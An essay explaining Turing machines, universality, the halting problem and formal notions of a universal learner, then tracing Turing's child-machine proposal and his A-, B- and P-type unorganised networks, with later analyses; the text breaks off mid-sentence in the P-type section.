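# Turing's learning machine and the idea of a universal learner

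## What is a universal computer, and what would a universal learner be?

A universal computer can do the work of any other computing machine if given a description of that machine. Every laptop and phone is one, apart from its limited memory. The British mathematician Alan Turing worked out the idea in 1936, before modern computers existed. Some years later, he proposed using such a computer to build a simple "child machine" and educate it, instead of writing by hand a program with the abilities of an adult mind. If one machine can compute everything computable, perhaps one learner can learn everything computable too. Whether that follows depends on what "universal" and "learner" mean, and both words now have exact definitions.

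### Turing machines

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, started from a person doing sums on squared paper. Such a person can take in only so many symbols at a glance and can be in only a finite number of states of mind. They can write down anything more complicated and come back to it. A Turing machine keeps only these features. It has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each blank or bearing one symbol. At any moment the machine scans one square. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table of rules specifies what to print on the square, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next.

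The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine that writes 010101... forever using two rules. In state 1, it prints 0, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2, it prints 1, moves right and returns to state 1. Harder tasks need more rules, but they use the same kinds of steps.

The definition sets no limit on tape or time, so some functions count as computable even though working them out might take more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. The lack of limits also makes the negative results stronger, because if no Turing machine can compute a function even with unlimited tape and time, faster chips will not help.

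Most computer scientists accept that Turing machines can carry out every calculation that a fixed mechanical procedure can. This claim is called the Church–Turing thesis, after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church. Nobody can prove it outright, because it equates an informal idea with a formal one. The evidence for it is that several other definitions of "computable", some of which look nothing like a machine with a tape, turned out to describe exactly the same functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* lists five such equivalences.

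### Numbered programs and the universal machine

A table of rules is a finite piece of text, so it can be turned into a number. Turing wrote each table with six letters and a semicolon, then replaced these seven signs with the digits 1 to 7. The rule "in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right, enter state 2" becomes "DADDCRDAA;" and then 3133253117. The whole table for a machine that prints 010101..., leaving every other square blank, becomes a 47-digit number. Most numbers don't describe a machine, but a program can check whether a number translates back into correctly written rules. A program can therefore go through 1, 2, 3 and so on, and list every Turing machine.

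Once a program is written as text, another machine can work on it. Turing's universal machine starts with the description of some machine M on its tape. Further along the tape, it keeps a record of M's situation: what is on M's tape, which square M is scanning, and what state M is in. In each cycle, it finds M's current state and symbol in the record, searches the description for the matching rule, and writes out the situation that rule produces. This takes only searching, comparing, copying and erasing. The procedure is the same for every M, so the same device can do a different job when given a different description.

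### Programs that never finish

Some programs run forever without giving an answer. For example, a program might look for the square root of a whole number by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on. It stops at 3 when given 9, but it never stops when given 10, because 10 has no whole-number square root and the program has no rule for stopping without one. Mathematicians call the function it computes partial, because it has no value for some inputs. A total function has a value for every input, so a program that computes it always finishes.

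It is easy to mend this particular program: make it stop once the squares pass the number it was given. What nobody can do is write a program that lists the total computable functions, all of them and nothing else. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives the proof in a few lines. Suppose there were such a list, f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. Write f(i, x) for the value of function number i on input x. A program can compute f: it runs the listing as far as entry i, then runs that entry on x, which is sure to finish. Now define a new function,

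g(x) = f(x, x) + 1.

If the list happened to begin with the functions 0, x and x², the first values would be these:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₀(x) = 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| f₁(x) = x | 0 | **1** | 2 |
| f₂(x) = x² | 0 | 1 | **4** |
| g(x) | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Each value of g is one more than the entry on the diagonal, which is why such proofs are called diagonal arguments. Since g always gives an answer and a program can compute it, g must be on the list, say at place k. Then g(k) equals f(k, k) because g is function number k, but by definition it also equals f(k, k) + 1. No number is one more than itself, so there is no such list.

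The same argument does not rule out a list of all programs, including those that never finish. The function g also has a place k in this list, but to compute g(k) the program must first compute g(k), so it runs forever. Neither side of the equation then has a value, so there is no contradiction. A machine that can imitate every program must therefore also imitate the ones that never finish, so any machine that always finishes must leave out some computable functions.

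We also cannot remove every program that stalls from the list of all programs. That would require solving the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish. Suppose a program H could decide this. Then we could build a program D that takes the number of a program, uses H to find out whether that program finishes when given its own number, and does the opposite, running forever if the program finishes and stopping if it doesn't. Given its own number, D would finish exactly if it does not finish. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Running a program and waiting doesn't always settle the question either, since a program that has run for a year may stop at the next step.

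Turing's own theorem of 1936 was slightly different. It showed that no machine can tell which machines meant to print digits forever will do so, and which will print only finitely many. Turing thought the most direct proof might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he gave a longer one, in which a machine imagined to make this distinction gets stuck when it reaches its own number.

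### Learners, predictors and bias

A learner is a rule that turns data into a hypothesis or a prediction. Much of the theory concerns a single task, in which bits arrive one at a time and, before each one, the learner gives the probability that it will be a 1. Sterkenburg defines a predictor as a rule that gives this probability after every possible finite string of bits. Many learning problems fit this task because text, pictures and measurements can all be coded as bits.

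Suppose the bits so far are 010101. They fit the rule "alternate forever", but they fit the rule "alternate for six places, then print only ones" equally well, and short programs exist for both. A learner that expects a 0 next has a preference that did not come from these six bits. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some continuations of the data to others that fit just as well.

The simplest learner in *Universal Learning Theory* (Hutter, 2011) starts from an ordered list of hypotheses, each of which generates one infinite sequence. It predicts with the first hypothesis that fits everything observed so far, and crosses out any that turn out wrong. If the true hypothesis is number m, the learner makes at most m − 1 mistakes, because each mistake removes at least one hypothesis ahead of the true one. The learner's bias is explicit in the order of the list, since it makes at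 most four mistakes if the true hypothesis is fifth but can make 999,999 if it is in millionth place.

When the list of hypotheses is finite, the learner does better by taking a majority vote. If it predicts whatever most of the remaining hypotheses predict, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so with 1,024 hypotheses it makes at most ten mistakes, wherever the true one is in the list. The learner still has a bias, which now lies in the choice of which 1,024 hypotheses to include, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true one is not among them.

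Sterkenburg calls it a basic lesson of machine learning that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which make it succeed in some circumstances and fail in others. Universal learning theory tries to make the assumption so weak that it hardly restricts anything. Hutter assumes only that the data have some computable structure, without specifying which. A learner can't simply list every computable sequence and learn as before, because no program can produce a list of exactly the computable sequences. A diagonal argument proves this, and a similar one shows that no computable learner can succeed on every computable sequence.

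### Three meanings of "general-purpose"

A "general-purpose" learner may mean one that can represent any computable behaviour, so that for each such behaviour, some setting of the learner produces it. A learner that stores its hypotheses as programs for a universal machine can do this. So can any Turing-complete system, which is one that can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, given enough time and memory. This ability does not guarantee that training can bring the learner to a given behaviour, or that the learner will predict well on data it has not seen.

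A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and the right weights may exist but be hard to find. Turing completeness describes what a network could compute with the right weights, as *Exactness at Inference* (2026) puts it. The usual way to look for them is gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) proves that networks exist that can express shapes with any chosen number of pieces and holes, but not that gradient descent would reliably find such a network. The paper adds that the functions a network can learn from a given starting point are typically fewer than those it can express.

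Cryptography gives a sharper example of a behaviour that is easy to represent but can't be learned from examples in a realistic amount of computing time. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, distinguishes what a system can express, what is computable and what is learnable, and describes cryptographic functions as computable but unlearnable. A secure pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret number into a long stream of bits that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. A universal machine can easily print the stream, but a learner that sees only the bits and has realistic computing time will do no better than guess. The example assumes that secure generators exist, and it applies only to learners with limited computing time, since one with unlimited time could try every possible secret.

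Training also requires someone who knows which behaviour is wanted and can correct the learner until it appears. A learner predicting new data has no such teacher. A machine that stored every bit it had seen and answered 0 about everything else would reproduce any past lesson perfectly, but it would get every second new bit of the alternating sequence wrong. In the most demanding sense, a general-purpose learner is one that predicts unseen data well, whatever computable source the data come from.

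There are two ways to make the idea of a universal learner exact. A predictor is universally reliable if it comes to predict correctly on every computable source. On a fixed sequence such as 010101..., the probability it gives to the actual next bit must approach 1. On a random source, such as a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.7, the probability it gives to a 1 must approach 0.7, except in cases that together have probability zero. The definition doesn't limit how long this takes, so a universally reliable predictor may be wrong for a very long time first.

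This kind of reliability is worth having only if the sources that generate data in the world are computable, which Sterkenburg considers hard to judge. The alternative is to restrict which predictors a method is compared with, rather than which sources generate the data. A predictor is universally optimal if, on every sequence, it does nearly as well as any predictor in the class of possible predictors.

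To say that one predictor does "nearly as well" as another, we need a way to score them. The usual method gives a predictor a loss of −log₂ p for each bit, where p is the probability it assigned to the bit that occurred. Over a hundred bits of 010101..., a predictor that always assigns probability one half has a total loss of 100, while a rival that assigns 0.9 to the correct bit each time has a total loss of about 15. The difference, about 85, is the first predictor's regret relative to the second, and it keeps growing as the sequence continues. A universally optimal predictor's regret relative to each rival stays below a fixed bound, however long the sequence, though the bound may differ between rivals. Such a predictor will still do badly on tosses of a fair coin, as will every other predictor.

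Neither definition requires the predictor to be computable, meaning that a computer could run it. A machine that people are to build and educate needs a computable predictor, and the existence of a universal computer does not show that a computable predictor can meet either definition.

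## What did Turing propose?

Turing first presented the idea of a learning machine in 1947, in a talk to the London Mathematical Society that survives as *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*. Most of the talk was about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he was designing for the National Physical Laboratory in London. Near the end, he addressed the common remark that computers can only carry out the processes they are instructed to do. He agreed that people had only used computers that way so far, but asked whether they must always be used that way.

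His machine was to keep its instructions in the same memory as its numbers, so a program could do arithmetic on its own instructions. The lecture, which the philosopher Jack Copeland reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (2004), gives the example of finding 1/a. The machine starts with a guess u and keeps improving it until a × u is close enough to 1. In each round it calculates a number that is 1 if the guess is good enough and 0 if it isn't, and adds this number to one of its instructions. Adding 0 leaves the instruction unchanged and the machine does another round, while adding 1 turns it into a different instruction that takes the machine out of the loop.

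A programmer foresees every detail of that change. Turing asked his audience to imagine a machine whose instructions had changed beyond recognition after a long run, but which was still doing worthwhile calculations. He compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from a master and added much more by his own work, and he felt obliged to call such a machine intelligent. He said that self-alteration provides a mechanism for learning from experience, "but this of course does not get us very far".

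Turing also thought that the machine would need contact with people. He argued that human mathematicians train for a long time and few of them add much to what is known, so it would be unfair to expect a machine to develop its abilities alone. Sterrett (2012), in *Bringing Up Turing's 'Child-Machine'*, points out that Turing eventually widened his analogy from the human brain to "the human community as a whole".

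### Sixty programmers for fifty years

The best-known version of the proposal is in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). The paper replaces the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. For comparison, he estimated the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ digits.

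Somebody would have to fill that storage. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so 10⁹ digits would take a million days of work. Sixty people could do it in fifty years if each worked about 333 days a year and nothing had to be thrown away. Turing concluded, "Some more expeditious method seems desirable."

Turing's *Can digital computers think?* (1951), a radio talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May that year, gives a better reason than a shortage of labour for not writing the program by hand, which is that nobody knows what to write. Turing argued from universality that if a brain is a machine whose behaviour can in principle be calculated, a suitably programmed computer with enough storage and speed will behave like a brain. He admitted that people could reasonably challenge these assumptions. The physicist Arthur Eddington, for example, had argued that quantum mechanics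 makes it impossible even in theory to predict the brain's behaviour.

Even if every assumption holds, the argument shows only that the program exists. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* Turing compared finding it to writing a treatise on family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island, with too little paper and no knowledge of the subject. Engineers could address the lack of space by building larger memories. As for what to write in the program, Turing said only that he believed the process of programming a machine to think would be closely related to teaching.

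### The child and its education

In 1950, Turing observed that an adult mind is the product of its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience that isn't education. He proposed to program only the initial state and then teach the machine. He guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that there was little enough mechanism to program easily. People still dispute that guess. He assumed, as a first approximation, that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. That is far less than the 3,000 years of work (sixty people for fifty years) that he estimated for programming an adult mind directly.

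Turing did not expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then alter it and try again. Turing compared this process with evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. The comparison leaves out the work each trial requires. If the only fair test of a child machine is a full education, the experimenter has to repeat that education for every design.

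The lessons would have to differ from a human child's. A machine without legs can't be told to go out and fill the coal scuttle, and it might not have eyes either. This did not much trouble Turing, because Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, had shown that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil have some way to communicate with each other.

### How much can rewards teach?

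The simplest way to teach the machine is by reward and punishment. The designer builds it so that actions shortly before a punishment signal become less likely to be repeated, and actions shortly before a reward become more likely. This definition doesn't require the machine to have feelings. The method is now called reinforcement learning, and *Towards Common-Sense Reasoning via Conditional Simulation* (Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum, 2012) credits Turing with the essence of it. Turing had tried it on one machine by 1950. Copeland thinks this was probably the machine in Turing's unpublished 1948 report.

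Turing thought that rewards and punishments could be only a part of teaching. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil roughly cannot exceed the total number of rewards and punishments. Each signal is one of two things, so n signals can distinguish at most 2ⁿ lessons. Twenty signals can distinguish 1,048,576 lessons, but a long text requires many more signals. There are 27ᵏ strings of k letters and spaces, so singling out one string of a thousand characters, when all are equally likely, takes at least 1,000 × log₂ 27 signals, or about 4,755. Turing gave the example of a child learning "Casabianca", a poem that children used to memorize. He said the child would be very sore by the end if the only way to discover the words was to guess them and receive a blow for every wrong guess.

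The same limit applies to his estimate for the imitation game. If a teacher had to supply all 10⁹ digits by reward and punishment, at one signal a second without a break, the education would take almost 32 years. This is an upper estimate, because a pupil that already expects English words needs fewer signals to learn a poem, and the limit does not cover what the machine learns from experience outside its lessons.

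Turing's remedy was to add what he called "unemotional" channels. The teacher first uses rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in some language, possibly a symbolic one. The teacher then gives orders through a separate channel, where a sentence can carry far more information than a reward. The machine still needs rewards and punishments, but many fewer.

### A child with logic built in

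Turing also allowed for a more complex child machine, with a complete system of logical inference built in. Its store would then mostly hold definitions and propositions, each with a status such as well-established fact, conjecture, proved theorem or statement by an authority. Some propositions would be imperatives, which the machine would act on as soon as it classed them as well established.

If the teacher tells such a machine "Do your homework now", the machine records as a fact that the teacher said this. It already holds as a fact that everything the teacher says is true. From these two facts it infers the imperative "Do your homework now", classes it as well established, and starts on the homework.

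A good reasoner needs more than valid rules, because the rules permit a very large number of next steps at every stage. Turing wrote that the choice among these steps separates "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", although both reason soundly. He therefore wanted the machine to follow imperatives about how to reason, such as one against using a method when another has been proved quicker. A teacher could supply some of these, and the machine might produce others itself by "scientific induction", or generalising from its experience. Freer and colleagues take this to mean that the machine must learn how to learn as well as learn facts.

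Turing was more explicit about that two years later, in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. He hoped for a snowball effect, in which each thing the machine learned would make the next easier to learn. A teacher ought to find that the machine had picked up some of the skills they had planned to teach it, without any special teaching. He said that this happens with intelligent people, and that if it doesn't happen with a machine, the machine lacks something.

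Braithwaite doubted that lessons would be enough. People adjust to almost any feature of their surroundings, and what they want determines which feature they attend to. A machine that could learn from experience in general might therefore need something like appetites. Turing did not answer this directly, saying only that he did not plan to teach a machine to throw temperamental scenes, though something of the sort might appear as a by-product of genuine teaching.

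### Fixed rules that change

Turing held that learning changes only some of a machine's rules. The rules that describe completely how the machine will react, whatever happens to it, never change. The rules that learning changes are "of a rather less pretentious kind" and hold only for a time. Without this distinction, a learning machine can look like a contradiction, because it is hard to see what learning could change if the machine's rules are fixed. Turing suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it stays in force while the laws made under it change.

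The universal machine already works like this. Its own table of rules is fixed, but the description of another machine on its tape is text that can be rewritten. Newman gave an example in the 1952 discussion. A program receives a chess problem in which White must force mate in two moves. It picks a move for White at random and analyses everything that could follow. If the move fails, the program reports this and stops. If the move works, the program prints the solution and replaces its instruction to choose at random with an instruction to try that move. The next time it runs, it gives the right answer immediately, even if its programmer never knew the answer.

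Newman thought this could fairly be called learning. Jefferson accepted that, but added that people also apply what they learn from one problem to others. Newman's program has stored the answer to one problem, which doesn't help it solve a different one.

Picking moves at random was also part of Turing's plan. He described learning as a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. One can search systematically, trying possibilities in order, or at random. A random search needs no record of what it has already tried, and it can't get stuck in a long stretch without solutions. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Systematic search is faster in this example, because the only answer is 81, which counting up from 51 reaches on the 31st try, while random guessing takes about 150 tries on average.

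Turing's argument for randomness in learning rests on a different assumption, that very many forms of behaviour would satisfy the teacher. If a fraction p of all the possibilities is satisfactory, random search takes 1/p tries on average, however the satisfactory ones are arranged. That means 100 tries if one possibility in a hundred is satisfactory, but an impractical 10³⁰ if only one in 10³⁰ is. Turing thought there was "probably" a very large number of satisfactory solutions, but he did not estimate their share of the total, which determines how long the search takes. He pointed out that evolution also searches at random, and must, because there is no way to keep track of every genetic combination already tried.

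A machine that has changed in these ways is hard to follow. In an ordinary calculation, the programmer aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He expected this to be most true late in the education of a machine that began as a well-tried child machine. This ignorance weakens one of his reasons for hoping to outpace evolution, because it makes it harder for an experimenter to trace a weakness to its cause.

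Turing saw the teacher's ignorance as an answer to Ada Lovelace. She had written in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* Turing granted that a machine does only what its orders tell it to. But people can give orders without knowing what will result, just as they can plant a seed without understanding germination.

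### The mathematical objection

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent, sufficiently powerful logical system contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing's 1936 work led to a similar result about machines. Some people concluded that a machine can never match a human mind, and Turing replied to them in 1947, 1950 and 1951.

The result, as Turing stated it in 1950, concerns a machine M that answers yes-or-no questions. M can be given a description of a machine and asked whether that machine will ever answer "yes" to anything. Every such M gives a wrong answer, or none, for at least one description. As in the halting problem proof, the machine described runs M on its own description and then does the opposite of what M answers. Anyone who follows the construction can see that a definite answer from M must be wrong. The objection is that the human mind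 has no such limitation.

Turing's short answer was that nobody had proved the human mind free of the limits that apply to machines. He thought the objection deserved a fuller reply, and added that people give wrong answers too often to be very pleased when a machine does. Besides, a question that defeats one machine might be answered correctly by another, and nobody can defeat all machines at once.

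He had made his main reply in the 1947 lecture. Under the theorem, a machine that must never be wrong has to leave some questions unanswered, while one that may guess can answer them all but will get some wrong. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new methods, and people forgive them, so Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", he said, but the theorems don't address how intelligent a machine may be if it isn't expected to be infallible.

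The theorem still applies after this reply, since a machine that guesses answers some questions wrongly and no machine answers them all correctly. Turing denied that intelligence requires answering every question correctly, but he also denied that guessing alone is worth anything. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk of about 1951 for another BBC programme, he pointed out that a machine that printed every possible statement would eventually print every true one, but its output would be worthless. The machine he had in mind would make mistakes, but its statements would be true more often than that machine's.

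Copeland suggests that, in Turing's view, learning finally defeats the objection. When a tutor gives a machine a better method after a wrong answer, the machine's description changes, so it becomes a different Turing machine that may succeed where the old one failed. This reply works as long as the improvements come from outside. If a machine revises its own methods by a fixed rule and without help, the whole process, including the revisions, is still one Turing machine, and the theorem applies to it.

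The philosopher John Lucas rejected Turing's answer and revived the objection in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose has since defended a version of it. Copeland replies that their argument, if sound, would rule out the mind being any of a very wide range of machines, including some more powerful than Turing machines. It would then be unclear what scientific account of the mind is still possible.

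### Memory and the prospect of being outstripped

In the *Heretical Theory* talk, Turing also proposed that the machine keep "indexes of experiences", an idea that appears nowhere else in his writings. In Copeland's account, an index might list the situations the machine has been in, the action it took in each, and whether the outcome was good or bad. The machine describes each situation by its features. When it has to choose an action, it looks up the features of its present situation to find what has worked before. If the machine finds several possible actions, it chooses between them using a rule, which it may have learned. Turing expected crude rules to be good enough, because engineers often solve problems with very crude rules of thumb. The teacher would mark outcomes as good or bad with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain.

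An index lets the machine learn more from each reward than Newman's chess program would, because the machine can apply a lesson from one situation to a new one with the same features. It also introduces an inductive bias, because the features determine which past situations count as similar to the present one. A machine with badly chosen features will look up the wrong experiences.

Turing thought that a learning machine might surpass its teachers. In 1947 he had already predicted that computers would take over the work of the people who programmed them, and that these people might try to protect their jobs by surrounding the work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". In *Can Digital Computers Think?* he said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" People would feel greatly humbled as a species, he said, even if they could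 keep the machines under control, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. He thought that if machines ever did surpass people, it would almost certainly happen within the next thousand years. The *Heretical Theory* ends with machines that "outstrip our feeble powers" and "take control".

### What Turing did not claim

None of these texts contains a theorem about what a child machine can learn. Turing wrote in his 1950 paper that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and he described two of his analogies as "recitations tending to produce belief". He wrote that the only really satisfactory support would be to wait until the end of the century and try the experiment. In 1952, when Newman asked about a test with no questions barred, Turing said success was at least a hundred years away.

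In 1950 Turing replied to Lovelace that if some machine can learn, then the Analytical Engine, being universal, could have imitated it given enough storage and speed. He did not infer from universality that learning machines exist. He thought such a machine was possible because of the human brain. Newman objected in 1952 that a program to find the best move in chess by analysing every variation would be easy to write but would take thousands of millions of years to run. Turing agreed that all the real technical difficulty was in the time required. He said one might think the whole thing hopeless if one didn't already know that brains do it within a reasonable time.

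Turing never promised a machine that could learn every computable pattern, and the brain is evidence only for one that can learn what people learn, with teachers to help it. In his 1950 paper he defied anyone to learn to predict the output of a short program he had written. He relied on "scientific induction" for generalising from what a machine has seen to what it hasn't, but gave no rule for it. He had the background to attempt one, since he and the statistician I. J. Good had developed new methods for weighing evidence while breaking the German Enigma cipher during the war. Freer and colleagues remark that if he ever thought of combining those methods with his learning machines, he seems not to have published the idea.

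## Did Turing's own learning machines work?

One of Turing's learning machines worked, in a limited sense. In the summer of 1948 he wrote *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for the National Physical Laboratory on machines that begin with little or no purpose and acquire one through training. Hardly any electronic computers existed yet, so he worked with pencil and paper. He trained one machine into a universal machine, but he did not think he had taught it the way people teach a child.

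According to Teuscher and Sanchez in *A Revival of Turing's Forgotten Connectionist Ideas*, the laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, dismissed the report as a "schoolboy essay". It wasn't published until 1968, so other people invented trainable networks without knowing about Turing's. In *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* (1996), Copeland and Proudfoot think Turing was probably the first person to consider computing with neuron-like units connected largely at random. The American researchers Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described networks of two-state neurons in 1943, but they wrote little about learning and did not propose training a randomly connected network to do a job.

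### Networks wired at random

Turing called a machine unorganised if it was built largely at random from standard parts. The simplest, the A-type, is a network of units that are each in state 0 or 1. Each unit has two inputs, and each input comes from a unit chosen at random, possibly the same unit. At every tick of a central clock, the unit's new state is 1 − xy, where x and y are the states its two sources had at the previous tick. The new state is therefore 0 if both sources were 1, and 1 otherwise. Engineers call this operation NAND, short for "not and".

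Turing's example has five units. This is how they are wired, and what happens over five ticks from one starting state:

| Unit | Sources | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

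At tick 1, for example, unit 5 goes to 0 because units 2 and 5 were both at 1. At tick 5 the network returns to its state at tick 3, so it keeps alternating between two patterns. Any A-type left to itself ends up in a cycle, because it has only finitely many states, 32 in this case.

Turing thought A-types were about the simplest model of a nervous system with randomly arranged neurons. He also suggested that an infant's cortex is an unorganised machine, which training then organises. He had no experiments on brains to support this.

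A suitable arrangement of NAND units can compute any function from a fixed number of input bits to output bits. For example, four units can compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs a and b is 1. The first unit computes m = 1 − ab. The second combines a with m, the third combines b with m, and the fourth combines the outputs of the second and third to give the exclusive-or. The timing is a problem because m is ready one tick later than a and b. Turing did not say how to deal with this. Copeland and Proudfoot suggest holding the inputs constant until the output has settled.

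If the inputs keep changing, A-types can do less. Orr and Martin (2011), in *Evolving A-Type Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for networks that could take a new pair of bits at every tick and give the exclusive-or of each pair in turn. They generated 16 billion networks at random, and none worked. They then generated another 16 billion, giving each unit a 20 per cent chance of being a "delay", which just passes on a bit one tick late. Of these, 1,342 succeeded, or about one in 12 million.

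Orr and Martin conjectured that the task is impossible without delays, but did not prove it. A short argument does. If one input of a NAND unit rises from 0 to 1, the unit's output can fall or stay the same, but it can't rise. A bit that affects the output k ticks later has passed through exactly k such units, whichever route it took. So if k is even, raising that bit can't lower the output, and if k is odd, raising it can't raise the output. But raising a has to raise the exclusive-or when b is 0 and lower it when b is 1, so no network of NAND units alone can perform the task.

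### Switches on the connections

An A-type has no parts meant for a trainer to adjust. Turing's B-type is an A-type in which a switch made of three units replaces every connection. Two of the units take both their inputs from each other, so each goes to the opposite of the other's last state. If one starts at 0 and the other at 1, they stay that way, and the pair stores one bit. The third unit combines this bit with the signal on the connection. It sends on the opposite of the signal if the stored bit is 1, and always sends a 1 if the stored bit is 0, which disables the connection.

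The trainer sets these switches from outside, which Turing called "interference". The five-unit network has ten connections, so as a B-type it has 35 units, and its ten switches can be set to invert or disable in 1,024 different combinations. Turing claimed that B-types with suitable settings will do "any required job", given enough time and enough units. In particular, he claimed a large enough B-type can be set up as a universal machine with a given storage capacity. He gave no proof, saying that it lay too far outside his main argument.

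For B-types as he defined them, the claim is false. Copeland and Proudfoot noticed that such a network can't compute even exclusive-or. Teuscher and Sanchez explain why. If both of a unit's connections are on, it receives the opposites of a and b, so its new state is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b),

which is 1 if a or b or both are 1. If one connection is off, the unit copies the other signal, and if both are off, it goes to 0. However many of these units are linked together, each of them can only be constant or indicate whether at least one of a certain set of inputs is 1. That rules out exclusive-or, and also "and" and "not".

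Copeland and Proudfoot repair the flaw by putting two switches in series on every connection. When both are on, the second undoes the inversion made by the first, so the units compute NAND again. Teuscher and Sanchez get the same effect more simply, with one switch and one plain inverting unit. Craig Webster, who built working simulations of these networks in 1994, ran into the same flaw. In *Unorganized machines and the brain*, an article on his website Compucology, he argues for leaving some connections without switches, which requires no new parts.

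With Copeland and Proudfoot's repair, for anything an A-type can compute, there is a modified B-type that can compute it too. Turing's claim was stronger because it covered any B-type with enough units, however it was randomly wired. The repair doesn't prove that a random network will contain the circuit the trainer needs.

Webster also points out, in Compucology's *The WB-type network, unstable states and evolution*, that a switch has two further settings. If both units of the pair start in the same state, they both flip at every tick, so the switch alternates between inverting and disabling. He thinks such switches might turn out to be useful in evolution. They don't fix Turing's original B-type, though, because each switch is still either inverting or disabling at any given tick, and those two operations were not enough.

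### Finding the right settings

Turing had no procedure for finding good settings, even when they existed. He hoped to simulate an unorganised machine on an electronic computer and program the teaching method into the computer as well. The experimenter would leave the system running for a while and then break in like an "inspector of schools" to check its progress. He never got far with this. By the time he had a powerful enough computer, he was working on biological growth. Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark ran the first computer simulation of a small neural network at MIT in 1954, the year Turing died.

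Copeland and Proudfoot think Turing lacked connections with adjustable weights, or something equivalent. Weights can change in small steps, whereas flipping a switch can change everything at once. Webster replies that several on-off channels can replace a graded one, since four together can carry five different values. That is true, but a trainer still needs a way to tell which switch to flip next.

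Webster and others have used artificial evolution instead. They start with a population of random networks, score each on the task, and let the better ones have more offspring, with random changes and exchanges of parts. As Orr and Martin note, Turing mentioned a "genetical search" only briefly and gave no details of how to train anything with it. Webster and Fleming therefore go too far in *Evolved Turing neural networks* when they present this method as Turing's own proposal for training B-types.

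Webster and Fleming used populations of 200 to 300 networks, with switches on only some of the connections. They evolved networks that add two one-digit binary numbers correctly. There are only four such sums, so a network can be scored on all of them, which leaves none to test whether it can handle cases it wasn't scored on. They also tried a harder task, in which the network outputs 1 if the first of two four-digit binary numbers is larger. After 500 generations, their best network was right in 192 of the 256 possible cases.

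That is 75 per cent. A network that only copied the first digit of the first number to its output would also be right in 192 cases, namely all 128 where the two first digits differ and 64 of the 128 where they are the same. The evolved network may have been doing something cleverer, but its score isn't evidence of that.

Teuscher and Sanchez evolved a network of 100 units to sort twenty patterns of 16 × 16 dots into X's and O's. They evolved the wiring for 200 generations with all the switches on, then froze it and altered only the switches. The method succeeded, though every pattern had counted towards the scores, so this too was not a test on unseen data. They concluded that the wiring mattered at least as much as the training, because training generally failed on a badly wired network. In other experiments, evolved networks solved only the simpler sorting problems in a reasonable time.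 These results are modest evidence, from small networks, against the hope that any randomly wired network can learn if it is trained well enough.

Orr and Martin had more success in comparing evolution with random search. Their evolutionary method did much better on three test problems, and exchanging parts between networks improved it further on two of them.

### Teaching by pleasure and pain

The machine Turing actually trained, the P-type, is a Turing machine with no tape and an incomplete table of rules, rather than a network. Turing called its N possible states situations and numbered them from 1 to N. In each situation s, the machine performs a visible action, then moves to one of two next situations, depending on a control digit. If the digit is 0, the next situation is the remainder when 2s is divided by N. If the digit is 1, it is the remainder when 2s + 1 is divided by N. A remainder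 of 0 stands for situation N.

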